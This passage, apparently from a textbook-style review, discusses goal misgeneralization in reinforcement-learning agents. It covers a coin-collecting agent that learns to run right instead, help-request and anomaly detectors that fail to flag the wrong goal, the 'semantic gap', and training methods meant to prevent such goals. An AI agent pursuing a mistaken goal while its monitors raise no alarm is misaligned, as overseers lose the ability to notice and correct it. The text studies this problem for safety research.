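The researchers next used an anomaly detector on the game's images and on the agent's internal representation of them. Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, though the one that used raw images did only slightly better. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests probably helped because some came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

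To find out what information was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two models directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. Both did far better than all the other methods. With the model that received the raw images, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the model that received only the agent's internal representation, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second model had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was.

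This suggests that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. The case resembles the classifier that learned no features for separating dogs from cats, because the agent could earn its reward without noticing the coin. The images contained the necessary information, but the helper learned which part mattered only by training on levels like those in the test, and a deployed system usually has no such examples. *YRC-Bench* (2025) extends the study of when agents should seek help by introducing a benchmark for learning to coordinate with experts.

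### Competence without an alarm

None of the formulations in the table reliably detects an agent with the wrong goal. Moving the coin changes few pixels, leaves the game's dynamics unchanged and may not make the agent uncertain. Failure detection comes closest, because jumping over the coin counts as a failure if someone has specified the coin as the goal. But the detector needs a signal that distinguishes this behaviour from success, and the agent's uncertainty did not provide one in time.

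The same problem can occur with an ordinary classifier and no shift. Suppose the hospital trains its system to predict which patients doctors sent for further tests, intending it to identify those who need them. If the doctors regularly overlooked one group of patients, an accurate system will overlook that group too. The X-rays are familiar, the patient mix is stable and the predictions match the records, so even a perfect failure detector would raise no alarm if it used those records as the correct answers. Hodge and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They note that most OOD research examines the learned component instead of its effects on the whole system.

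Some researchers try to prevent wrong goals during training instead of detecting them later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an agent that should find a piece of cheese but may learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. The training method searches for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. If the agent ignores the cheese, the method can move the cheese away from the corner until going there no longer works. The paper describes this as promising, but the method can only choose from the kinds of levels its designers made available. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, the agent can keep the wrong goal with zero regret.

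Another approach is to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents from more than 100 training pipelines, testing each pipeline in more than 250 OOD environments. Such tests can show before deployment that an agent prefers running right to collecting coins, as long as at least one environment has coins that the agent can't collect just by running right.
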